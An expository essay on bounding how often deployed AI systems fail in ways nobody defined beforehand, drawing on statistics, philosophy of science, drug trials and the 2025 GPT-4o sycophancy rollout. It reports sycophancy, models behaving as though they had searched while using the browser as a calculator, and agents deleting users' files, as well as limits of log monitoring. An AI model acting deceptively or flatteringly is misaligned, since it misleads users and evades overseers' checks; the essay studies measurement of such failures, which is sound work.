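# Bounding the Rate of AI Failures That Nobody Has Defined in Advance

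## What a bound on a failure rate requires

Deployment logs record what an AI system did in real use, such as a chatbot's conversations with its users or the commands an AI agent issued during a task. Companies that run these systems search the logs for harmful or unwanted behaviour and estimate how often it occurs. This is ordinary statistics when someone has described the behaviour beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether the same logs can bound the rate of failures that nobody had described when the company collected them.

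### From logs to a count

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what logs can hold: the user's messages and the developer's instructions, the model's replies, any reasoning it wrote out before replying, its calls to tools such as a web browser, what those tools returned, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. To measure a failure rate from logs, an analyst first decides what one item is (a single reply, a whole conversation, an attempt at a task) and then needs a grader, a fixed procedure that labels each item as showing a given failure or not. A grader can be a simple text search, but more often it is a language model following written instructions that define the behaviour and give examples of what counts. The failure rate is the probability that a randomly drawn item shows the failure.

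Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counted sycophancy this way. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the company says it used a classifier to check whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged, praise ideas in proportion to their merit and speak frankly. By that definition, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality.

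A measured failure rate depends on how failure is defined. Dubois and colleagues describe an attempt to find out how often AI agents had refused to carry out cybersecurity exercises. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" turned up a few cases, but a manual check showed that models worded their refusals in many ways, some without any of the obvious phrases. The team then wrote a rubric with four grades, from no refusal to persistent refusal. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, using a strict definition (harmful output only), a medium one that adds failures to refuse, and a broad one that also adds gibberish. Google's Gemma model produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of responses, so which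 model looks worse depends partly on which of these counts as a failure.

### The bound when the count is zero

Suppose a grader goes through n items and finds nothing. The true rate p may still be above zero. If each item shows the failure with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that all n items come up clean is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

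(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, which people round to 3/n and call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who reported complication rates of zero to use the rule. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. These results were compatible with true risks of 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

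AI companies have far larger samples. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI uses before a release. The company takes real conversations with an older model, regenerates the last reply with the new model, and counts failures among the results. To check their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the researchers drew about 700,000 conversations from its actual use in March 2026. If a grader found no instance of some failure in a sample of that size, the bound would be 2.996/700,000, or about 4.3 in a million, because at any higher rate the sample would contain at least one instance more than 95% of the time. Even within that bound, a service that sends ten million replies a day could produce 43 such failures daily.

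The calculation assumes that the items are independent, but logged items often aren't, since one user may send fifty similar requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a cluster of related items and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 700,000 items provide roughly as much information as 206,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 4.3 to about 15 in a million. Kaur treats this substitution as a first approximation, but it is certain that ignoring the clustering makes the bound too low.

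Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the failure rate under a different one, unless something links the two. The 700,000 conversations exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, so a bound computed from them covers only ordinary ChatGPT use by people who let OpenAI use their data.

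The bound also depends on the grader's recall, the share of real instances it catches. If the grader misses half of them, the bound will be too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from medicine, similarly advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was.

### Why the description comes before the count

In the equation above, p has no value until someone defines the event whose probability it is. Kaur writes that the scoring rule "defines the event counted and hence defines p", and a stricter rule applied to the same model yields a different p. The older medical literature assumes that the event is already defined. Eypasch and colleagues quote the original wording of the rule of three, which concerns patients who did not show "the event about which we are concerned". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics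 paper on the same situation, restricts it to an event "that is conceivably possible" and has not yet occurred in the data, so someone has already conceived of the event.

The order matters because the 5% is a frequency over repeated samples for a fixed description. An analyst who reads the logs first and then writes a description that fits none of them will always count zero, whatever the true rate, which makes the 5% meaningless. The description can still be newer than the logs. A company can write a rule today and run it over last year's conversations, and the bound will hold for last year's use as long as the contents of those conversations did not shape the rule.

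The rule for what counts as a failure could simply be "anything harmful", and some of the arguments about undefined failures depend on such a rule. But a grader or a human reviewer still has to apply it to each item, so the resulting bound covers only what that grader or reviewer would recognise as harmful.

### Several bounds at once

A developer who tracks three failure types, each with its own 95% bound, runs a 5% risk of error on each. The chance that at least one of the three bounds is too low is at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%. This follows from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several errors is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. The developer can use the 15% figure without knowing how the errors are related. The true chance would be 14.3% if the errors were independent and 5% if they always occurred together.

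To hold the joint risk at 5% over ten types, the developer allots 0.5% to each and solves (1 − p)^n = 0.005. If the developer finds no failures in n items, this bounds each type's failure rate at about 5.3/n, or 7.6 in a million for 700,000 items. Covering ten types instead of one therefore raises the bound only modestly. But the developer has to divide the risk by the number of types, and can only assume that number if nobody has described the types. Williams and colleagues assumed at most ten.

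### What "undefined" can mean

An undefined failure type is one for which nobody had written a rule when the company collected the logs. The rule might be missing for quite different reasons.

Sometimes a failure occurs that nobody had thought of. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to use their web browser as a calculator while behaving as though they had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and know of no other significant new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. A safety team would probably not have described this behaviour in advance. With a description, however, a grader could count instances, and it found 35.2 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real use.

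Sometimes a behaviour is well known but nobody measures it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o passed its review. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly" off. But offline evaluations and trials with small groups of users looked good, and no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. This kind of gap is comparatively easy to fix, because someone can write the rule and run it, as Anthropic later did with its classifier.

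The hardest failures to define are those that can be recognised only by their consequences. Kaur mentions thalidomide among the disasters that followed when regulators took small trials without adverse events as evidence of safety. The drug, a sedative, caused limb malformations in children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. A record of the prescription, or of the patient sleeping well that night, would have shown nothing wrong. Similarly, if an AI agent sets up a server with a weakness that an attacker exploits a year later, the agent's log looks like competent work. Reading the log more carefully may not help, because the evidence of harm lies outside it.

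### Which rate the bound concerns

People who ask how common undefined failures could be may mean any of several quantities, and a good bound on one can be of little use for bounding another. Suppose there are 1,000 undefined failure types, each appearing in one item in a million, and no item shows more than one. Together, they affect one item in 1,000.

The highest rate of any single type is then 1 in a million, but the total rate of undefined failures is 1,000 times greater, or 1 in 1,000. A developer could prove that no type occurs more than 4.3 times in a million uses and still run a system that fails in an undefined way once in every thousand uses.

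The chance that the next item shows a new type of failure is a separate quantity, which statisticians call the unseen mass. In a sample of 700,000 items, each of the 1,000 types has about an even chance of not appearing, so roughly 500 remain unseen. Their combined probability is about 1 in 2,000. The unseen mass falls as the sample grows, while the total failure rate stays the same.

This calculation assumes that someone notices every failure in the sample. In real logs, a type of failure can appear hundreds of times without anyone remarking on it. A type is unseen if the sample doesn't include it and undefined if nobody has described it in writing, so a statistical method built for unseen types does not automatically apply to undefined ones.

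### Finding a failure and bounding its rate

An investigator needs only one convincing example to find a failure, and it can come from anywhere, including a complaint or a search aimed at the strangest conversations. That example proves that the rate is above zero, but usually not much more. A bound on the rate requires a fixed description of the failure, a grader with known recall and a sample that represents the use in question. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues recommend reading logs freely to form hypotheses, but warn that such exploration is not rigorous evidence until a systematic analysis follows it. Williams and colleagues follow the same order. They first use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the regenerated replies, and add any they care about to their list. They freeze a grader prompt for each type and start counting only after that.

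The size of an experiment limits how rare a failure it can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that its experiments could not measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even when failures are more common than that, an audit that finds none may have missed them. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, but how reassuring this is depends on how many new types the audit would have caught.

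There are four views on what an analyst can learn from logs about undefined failures. The strictest is that a count covers only the failures someone has already thought of, so a clean record puts no bound on the rate of any others. A more hopeful view, based on the statistics of rare types, is that the analyst can estimate the total rate of unseen types from the types that did appear, especially singletons, which appear exactly once. A third view is that the analyst should bound the rate of each unseen type separately, rather than the total, using the union bound, an assumed limit on the number of types, and an assumed recall for the audit. The fourth is that investigators must first search the logs without a list and describe the failures they find, and only then count them.

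## The view that counts can only test failures someone has already thought of

The strictest view assumes that people can only observe what they already have some reason to look for. Philosophers of science defended this premise long before chatbots existed, and some researchers who worry about advanced AI have since reached a similar position.

### Why observation needs a question

The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in *Scientific Inquiry* (1966) that scientists can't start by recording all the facts, then classify them, and only afterwards look for general laws. The first step would never end, because they would have to measure every grain of sand on every beach and note every thought they had while doing it. Recording only the relevant facts doesn't help much, because a fact has to be relevant to something. Hempel thought that even a clearly stated problem doesn't determine which facts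 are relevant, and that an investigator also needs a tentative answer to the problem.

Hempel's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s, who wanted to know why childbed fever killed so many women in one of its two maternity divisions. One theory was that the priest frightened women into illness when he walked through the wards to reach dying patients, behind an attendant ringing a bell. This theory gave Semmelweis a reason to send the priest by another route, but no reason to ask who had washed their hands. He rerouted the priest, and the deaths continued. Handwashing became relevant to the same problem only later, when he came to suspect that doctors were carrying infectious matter from the dissecting room.

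Hempel likewise wrote that analysis and classification "are blind" without hypotheses about how things are connected. Semmelweis, for example, could have grouped his maternity patients by age, address, marital status or diet and learned nothing about who would fall ill.

Karl Popper, in *Science as Falsification* (1963), recalled starting a lecture in Vienna by telling a group of physics students to observe carefully and write down the results. They asked what they should observe. Popper explained that observing always involves selecting, and that describing an observation involves judging some things to be alike, which is only possible from some point of view. For example, a hungry animal divides its surroundings into what it can eat and what it can't, while a fleeing animal sees escape routes and hiding places.

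A company with 700,000 stored conversations is in much the same position as those students. Every conversation has a length, a language, a time of day, a subject and a number of commas. An analyst could divide the conversations in endless ways, nearly all of which would have nothing to do with harm.

Using software for this still requires a choice about which things count as similar. Popper considered a machine that learns regularities from sequences of coloured counters, and pointed out that its builders must decide beforehand which things it will treat as the same. A program that groups similar conversations also has a measure of similarity built into it, and might group two polite medical answers together even though one recommends a lethal dose. The argument is weaker for today's language models, because a model trained on a large share of human writing can apply far more categories than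 its makers listed. But it still applies only some categories, and the analyst may not know which.

Hempel also noticed that social scientists sometimes try to test a new hypothesis with census data and find that nobody recorded the variable they need. Logs contain whole conversations, where a census has only a few answers, so an analyst can often go back and count a failure that somebody named later. But logs are no better than a census when the analyst needs a fact that isn't in the conversation.

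### Not knowing what to look for

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) applies a similar argument to AI. In most engineering, people build something, see what goes wrong, and fix it. The essay is about situations where they don't see what goes wrong, one reason being that they don't know what to look for.

Suppose someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that they can build in a garage. The design works, and they publish it. They never think to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, so the model, which would have said yes, doesn't mention it. In the log, the request is sensible, the answer is correct and the user is satisfied, so a grader looking for errors, rudeness or unnecessary refusals would pass it.

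One extra question would have been enough there, but not for Wentworth's medieval lord, who is at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees the enemy run water through a heap of dung and mix what comes out with coal and brimstone, which looks no more dangerous than a religious ceremony. Suppose one AI adviser warns of an explosion, and another says the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them. He could test the first claim only by mixing explosives, following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. A company that asks an AI system what else to look for in its logs could face the same difficulty.

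The historical example is leaded petrol. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests of the fuel did not reveal the harm to people, which became visible only after decades and in a large population.

Wentworth concedes that observation can sometimes draw attention to a problem that everyone had ignored, as long as the problem occurs during testing. This matters more for deployment logs than for laboratory tests, because failures that no tester provoked can occur in deployment. The fusion plans would be in the logs from the day the user asked for them, and a reviewer might notice them by luck. But even a perfect record of every visit to a filling station would contain no sign of the harm from leaded petrol.

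Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, raise this problem for developers' tests for dangerous abilities. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, devise a stand-in task for each, and try to get the model to do it. If it can't, they treat the model as safe in that respect. This conclusion depends on the evaluators having thought of every route to harm that the model could find. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, if its experts can find every route that an attacker would. They see no comparable standard for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would. They want regulators to require developers to publish and defend such assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate.

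A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), adds that succeeding at a task proves a model has an ability, but failing is little evidence that it lacks one. In one evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several.

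Only part of this view applies to logs. An evaluator designing a test has to imagine both the situation in which a model might do harm and what the harm would look like. With logs, users supply the situations, including many that no evaluator would have invented, but someone still has to recognise the harm.

### What a test for any difference can detect

A natural response is to test whether anything has changed instead of looking for particular failures. Goodness-of-fit tests do this by checking whether a sample differs too much from a reference distribution. A company could use one to compare its AI's replies this month with last month's, without specifying which failures to look for.

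Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit on how general such a test can be. The test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is a real difference. Statisticians often set its false-alarm rate, α, at 5%. A direction is a way the data could depart from the reference, such as replies becoming longer on average or more varied in length. Two directions are orthogonal if, roughly, a departure in one does not show up as a departure in the other, and there are infinitely many orthogonal directions.

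Now take all departures up to some size K, measured relative to the random noise in the sample. For each of a set of orthogonal directions, take the test's highest power within that size, subtract α, and square the result. Janssen showed that, for every possible test, the sum of these squares is at most

α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

With α = 0.05 and K = 2, this comes to 0.0475 × 53.6, or about 2.55. A test designed for one known direction would detect a departure of size 2 about 64% of the time. Reaching 50% power in one direction uses 0.45², or about 0.2, of this 2.55, so a test can reach it in at most 12 directions. If the power is spread evenly, each direction gets at most 21% when there are 100 directions and at most 6.6% when there are 10,000, which is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Janssen's later paper *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* reports that even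 the best achievable power becomes flat when a test has to cover many directions at once.

A general test is better at detecting some departures than others, even if its user doesn't know which. The popular Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of observations below each value with the expected share, and raises an alarm if the largest gap is too big. Janssen explains that it is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to shifts in the median. A company that applied it to the length of replies would notice a modest change in the typical length much sooner than a change in a few extreme ones. Janssen advises finding out which departures the tests in one's software detect well, and choosing between them based on what matters in the experiment.

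The theorem is about departures that are barely detectable, so it is less damaging than it may seem. With four times as much data, the same departure has size 4 instead of 2, and the ceiling on the sum rises from 2.55 to about 422,000, which rules out very little. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will eventually detect any fixed departure if the sample keeps growing. The theorem also assumes that whatever can happen under the altered distribution could have happened under the normal one. If a failure is so bizarre that it never occurs in normal use, one instance is enough to detect it. The failures that remain hard to find are rare and look ordinary, such as four subtly bad replies among 700,000.

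Developers update a model to change its replies, so they expect a difference. When the alarm goes off, they still have to decide whether the change is for the worse, and more data won't solve that problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced this decision with the flattering version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Before the release, the company ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare the results with those for the old one. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, these tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the company tried several candidates and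 that the clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

OpenAI's update added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company was therefore using users' approval both to train the model, in part, and to judge whether the training had worked. The A/B tests detected the change in the model's behaviour, but it counted as an improvement because users liked being flattered, so testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

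The people who noticed something wrong were using their own judgement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In either case, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than an impression that had not been measured.

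The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had gone out to a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the restored version was one of them.

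People had imagined this failure in some detail before it happened, so the episode doesn't prove that measurements miss whatever nobody has imagined. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" in its version of April 11, two weeks before the release. The section told the model to act as "a firm sounding board" for people's ideas. In one of its examples of a violation, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, and the model praises it without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables. OpenAI could have written a grader from that section in an afternoon. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

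The same investigation contains an episode that fits the strict view better. In March 2025, before HH existed as a product, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company hadn't seen this behaviour before. OpenAI's investigators were already searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and material involving child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The company therefore learned of the disturbing conversations from users' emails and did not see how common they were. Once it had categories to count, it examined a sample of conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

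Even here, a lack of imagination only partly explains why there was no count. OpenAI's staff had argued about emotionally vulnerable users since 2020, when people were falling in love with companions on Replika, an app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there at the time, told the Times that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

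### Counting an outcome without knowing its cause

The argument from Hempel and Popper shows that counting requires a description of what is counted. But the description can name an outcome, such as death, without specifying how it comes about.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a good test of whether this helps. A heart attack can leave a person with extra heartbeats, which sometimes turn into a fatal rhythm, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. Pratt and Moyé report in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that researchers designed CAST to test whether this treatment reduced deaths from arrhythmia. They enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and whose extra beats the drugs did suppress, so the treatment was working by the measure doctors had relied on when prescribing it.

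Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, a difference of about one additional death for every 21 people treated. An early analysis in 1989 had put the risk of death from arrhythmia at 3.6 times the risk on placebo, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) still gives that figure. The final count was 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo, or about 2.6 times the risk. The researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs.

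The drugs were expected to reduce deaths, but counting deaths showed that they increased them. Nobody needed to know how the drugs killed people to detect this, and the mechanism was still unknown when the final results came out. The choice of outcome was crucial, however, because fainting, non-fatal heart attacks, heart failure and several other complications were about equally common in both groups. Tracking only these complications would have made the drugs look harmless.

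Semmelweis's hospital is a second example, although Hempel used it to argue for the importance of hypotheses. In 1844, childbed fever killed 260 of the 3,157 mothers in the First Division, or 8.2%, and 2.3% of those in the Second. Two years later the figures were 11.4% and 2.7%. Before anyone had a correct idea of the cause, these figures showed that something in the First Division was killing women. Semmelweis needed hypotheses only to find out what it was.

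Counting an outcome in deployment logs bounds how often each of its causes produces it, including causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose an AI coding agent carries out 700,000 independent tasks, and a grader that misses nothing finds 20 in which the agent deleted files that the user wanted to keep. By the same reasoning as for a count of zero, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such deletions is about 42 in a million. This bound applies to all the causes together, so it also applies to each one separately. The developer doesn't have to assume how many causes there are or divide the 5% risk of error among them, because the calculation bounds only the rate of the outcome.

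However, the bound covers only deletions, not everything that might lead to them. If an undescribed fault in the agent causes a deletion only one time in ten, the fault could occur in up to 420 tasks in a million. If the fault causes only other kinds of damage, the bound doesn't limit how often it occurs.

### Objections to the heart-drug example

CAST did have a hypothesis, as a defender of the strict view could point out. Its designers counted deaths because they wanted to know whether the drugs prevented them, which explains why the data existed. But their hypothesis was that the drugs saved lives, and the count revealed a harm that was not part of it. If merely thinking that deaths matter is enough for a hypothesis, then almost any count has one, and requiring a hypothesis excludes little.

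A more serious objection is that the death count was informative only because there was a placebo group to compare it with. People who have had heart attacks often die, so 63 deaths among 755 of them would not have looked alarming otherwise. Logs from a model that everyone uses provide no such comparison. OpenAI's A/B tests did provide one, but the failure improved the outcome they measured. An analyst can expose an unexpected harm this way only with both a comparison group and an outcome that the harm makes worse.

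Someone also has to treat the count as evidence. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier trial in which Cowley and colleagues gave the antiarrhythmic drug lorcainide to 48 patients and a placebo to 47. After six weeks, nine patients on the drug had died and one on the placebo. The trial's main measure was severe arrhythmia, which appeared in 2 of the 24 drug patients who still had recordings in the sixth week and 13 of the 34 on placebo. These figures left out the patients who had died, since they had no recordings. Cowley and colleagues concluded that lorcainide was effective and remarked that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. Because they regarded survival as outside the study's purpose, they did not treat the difference in deaths as evidence of harm, which is consistent with Hempel's view.

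Philosophers disagree about how much to conclude from these drugs. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts, Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should prefer statistics on outcomes to reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that the drug industry's financial interests had distorted the evidence, so the case can't support a general lesson. His criticism doesn't undermine the much narrower point that counting deaths can reveal a harm whose mechanism nobody has described.

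### A strong claim and a weak one

The strict view conflates two claims. The stronger claim is that logs can't bound the rate of a failure unless someone has already hypothesized that particular failure. The weaker claim is that logs can't bound anything without some rule for classifying their contents.

CAST and the Vienna death records count against the strong claim, and the philosophers' texts support it less than they seem to. Hempel wrote that a classification must rest on hypotheses if it is to lead to an explanation. But a bound on a rate is not an explanation, and it can be correct even if nobody has any idea why the event happens. Popper required a point of view, but accepted that an interest or a need could supply one. Wanting users to keep their files is such an interest, and it is enough to start counting lost files.

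The weak claim is true, since every bound, including the rule of three, needs a defined event. But it is much less restrictive than the view that someone must already have thought of each failure. A rule can be broad enough to cover failures that nobody has pictured individually. A rule that sorts failures into types as they turn up may also be enough to estimate the total rate of the types still unseen, as the singleton method attempts to do.

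How much the weak claim rules out in practice depends on whether the logs contain outcomes as unmistakable as a death. A coding agent's logs often do, since deleted files, failed payments and crashed servers leave traces that a simple program can count. A chatbot's logs contain fewer such outcomes. Judging by their ratings and daily visits, the people who became convinced that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe were among its most satisfied users.

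## The view that the total rate of unseen types can be estimated

A sample gives evidence about what is missing from it. If a birdwatcher has recorded 200 birds and has seen every species on the list many times, the next bird will probably belong to one of them. If 100 of the 200 birds are the only ones recorded of their species, the list is far from complete. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for using such a record to estimate the probability that the next bird will be a new species. The method came out of his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Besting Good—Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025).

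To apply the method to deployment logs, an analyst needs a rule for telling types apart but doesn't have to list the types beforehand. The method estimates the unseen mass, which is the combined probability of all types that have not appeared in the sample.

### How singletons estimate the unseen mass

Suppose that items are independent, that each belongs to exactly one type, and that type i has probability p_i. The chance that type i is missing from all n items is (1 − p_i)^n. When it is missing, it adds p_i to the unseen mass. Summing over all types gives the expected unseen mass:

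Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n

Nobody knows the values of p_i, so an analyst can't calculate this directly. But the analyst can count singletons. Type i appears exactly once with probability n × p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), because any of the n items could be the one that shows it, and the other n − 1 must not. Summing over all types and dividing by n gives the expected share of singletons:

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The expected share of singletons equals the expected unseen mass after n − 1 items instead of n. One item makes almost no difference in a large sample, so the share of singletons estimates the unseen mass. On average, this estimate is too high by at most 1/n. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

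This can also be seen without algebra by removing each item from the sample in turn and checking whether its type appears among the rest. The type is missing only if the item is a singleton, so the fraction of items whose type is missing equals the share of singletons.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model is asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It names Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Because three of the 15 answers are singletons, meaning they appear only once, the estimated chance that the next answer is a new one is 20%. The true figure is 21%. One more singleton would have raised the estimate by almost seven percentage points, and the paper warns that such estimates are fragile in small samples.

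Suppose a developer examines one million transcripts, sorts the failures by type, and finds 12 types that appear exactly once. Transcripts without a failure all count as one very common type. The estimated unseen mass is 12 in 1,000,000. A service with a million similar conversations a day could therefore expect about 12 of them to show a type of failure absent from the sample. Failure types that appear hundreds of times don't affect the estimate.

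A single transcript can contain several failures. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) show in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* that the same formula still works in this case, but it estimates the expected number of new failure types in the next transcript.

### How far off the estimate can be

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use singletons to explain why language models invent facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model fresh from the first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their appendix also restates an older guarantee about the Good–Turing estimate, which holds whatever the probabilities of the types are. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true unseen mass by no more than

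1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For one million transcripts and γ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.21%, and multiplying it by 2.42 gives an error of 0.51%, or 507 in 100,000. The developer who found 12 singletons can therefore be 95% confident that the unseen mass is below about 508 in 100,000. The singletons contribute only 1.2 of this, so the bound would be almost the same if the developer had found none. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1.2 in 100,000 would take about 180 billion transcripts.

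The guarantee is so loose because it has to cover the worst case. Replacing one transcript with another can change the number of singletons by up to two, and the proof allows for this change at each of the million transcripts. In real logs, swapping one ordinary conversation for another doesn't change the number of singletons.

A developer who sorts only failures can get a much lower upper bound. Ayed and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most about 2W/n, where W is the average number of types per item. If 1,000 of the million transcripts contain one failure each, W is about 0.001, and the typical error is at most √(2 × 0.001/1,000,000), or 4.5 in 100,000. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its typical range, implies that the error exceeds 20 in 100,000 at most 5% of the time, so the upper bound falls from 508 to about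 21 in 100,000. This assumes that failure types occur independently and that the developer knows W, which is easy to estimate from the logs. Ayed and colleagues also proved that no other method could do much better in the worst case. With these numbers, every method has a typical error of at least 0.8 in 100,000 for some set of failure rates.

The bound becomes tighter still with an approximation. If the number of times each rare failure appears follows a Poisson distribution, independently of the others, then the variance of the error is

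(expected singletons + 2 × expected doubletons)/n²

where a doubleton is a type that appears exactly twice. With 12 singletons and, say, six doubletons, the standard deviation is √24 in a million, or 0.49 in 100,000. If the error is also roughly normal, the 95% upper bound is about 2.0 in 100,000.

Approximations of this kind break down when there are few singletons. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) describes an interval that shrinks to the single value zero when the sample has no singletons. When the sample has some, but the estimate is small compared with its uncertainty, the paper sets the interval's upper end to 100%. A developer whose logs contain no singletons can instead use the reasoning behind the rule of three. If the expected number of singletons were above three, fewer than 5% of samples would contain none. The expected unseen mass is therefore probably below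 about 3/n, or three in a million here.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can estimate the unseen mass reliably in relative terms for every distribution, so a better formula would not remove the need for assumptions. For some distributions, the ratio of the estimate to the true value never settles near one, however large the sample. Han and colleagues improve on Good–Turing at a different task, estimating the probability of each individual type.

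All these results assume that items are independent. If one user triggers the same failure 50 times, it no longer counts as a singleton, even though only one person has encountered it, and the estimate is too low. A developer can avoid this by counting users instead of transcripts, but the result will then be the chance that the next user, rather than the next transcript, produces a new type of failure.

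### A limit that depends on the number of types

An analyst who is willing to assume a maximum number of types can limit the unseen mass before looking at any data. A type adds little to the expected unseen mass if it is very common, since it will almost certainly appear in the sample. It also adds little if it is extremely rare, since p is then tiny. The worst case lies in between. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, show that p(1 − p)^n is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), where it is just under 1/(en), e being about 2.718. If there are K types, the expected unseen mass is therefore at most

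K/(en)

With 1,000 types and 700,000 transcripts, this comes to 1,000/(2.718 × 700,000), or about 5.3 in 10,000. To bring it below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 3.7 million transcripts.

The same formula applies to faults in ordinary software. Suppose a program has K faults, and its developers remove each one completely the first time it causes a failure. After n runs, the remaining faults have never caused a failure, so their expected combined failure rate is at most K/(en). With ten times as many runs, this limit is ten times lower.

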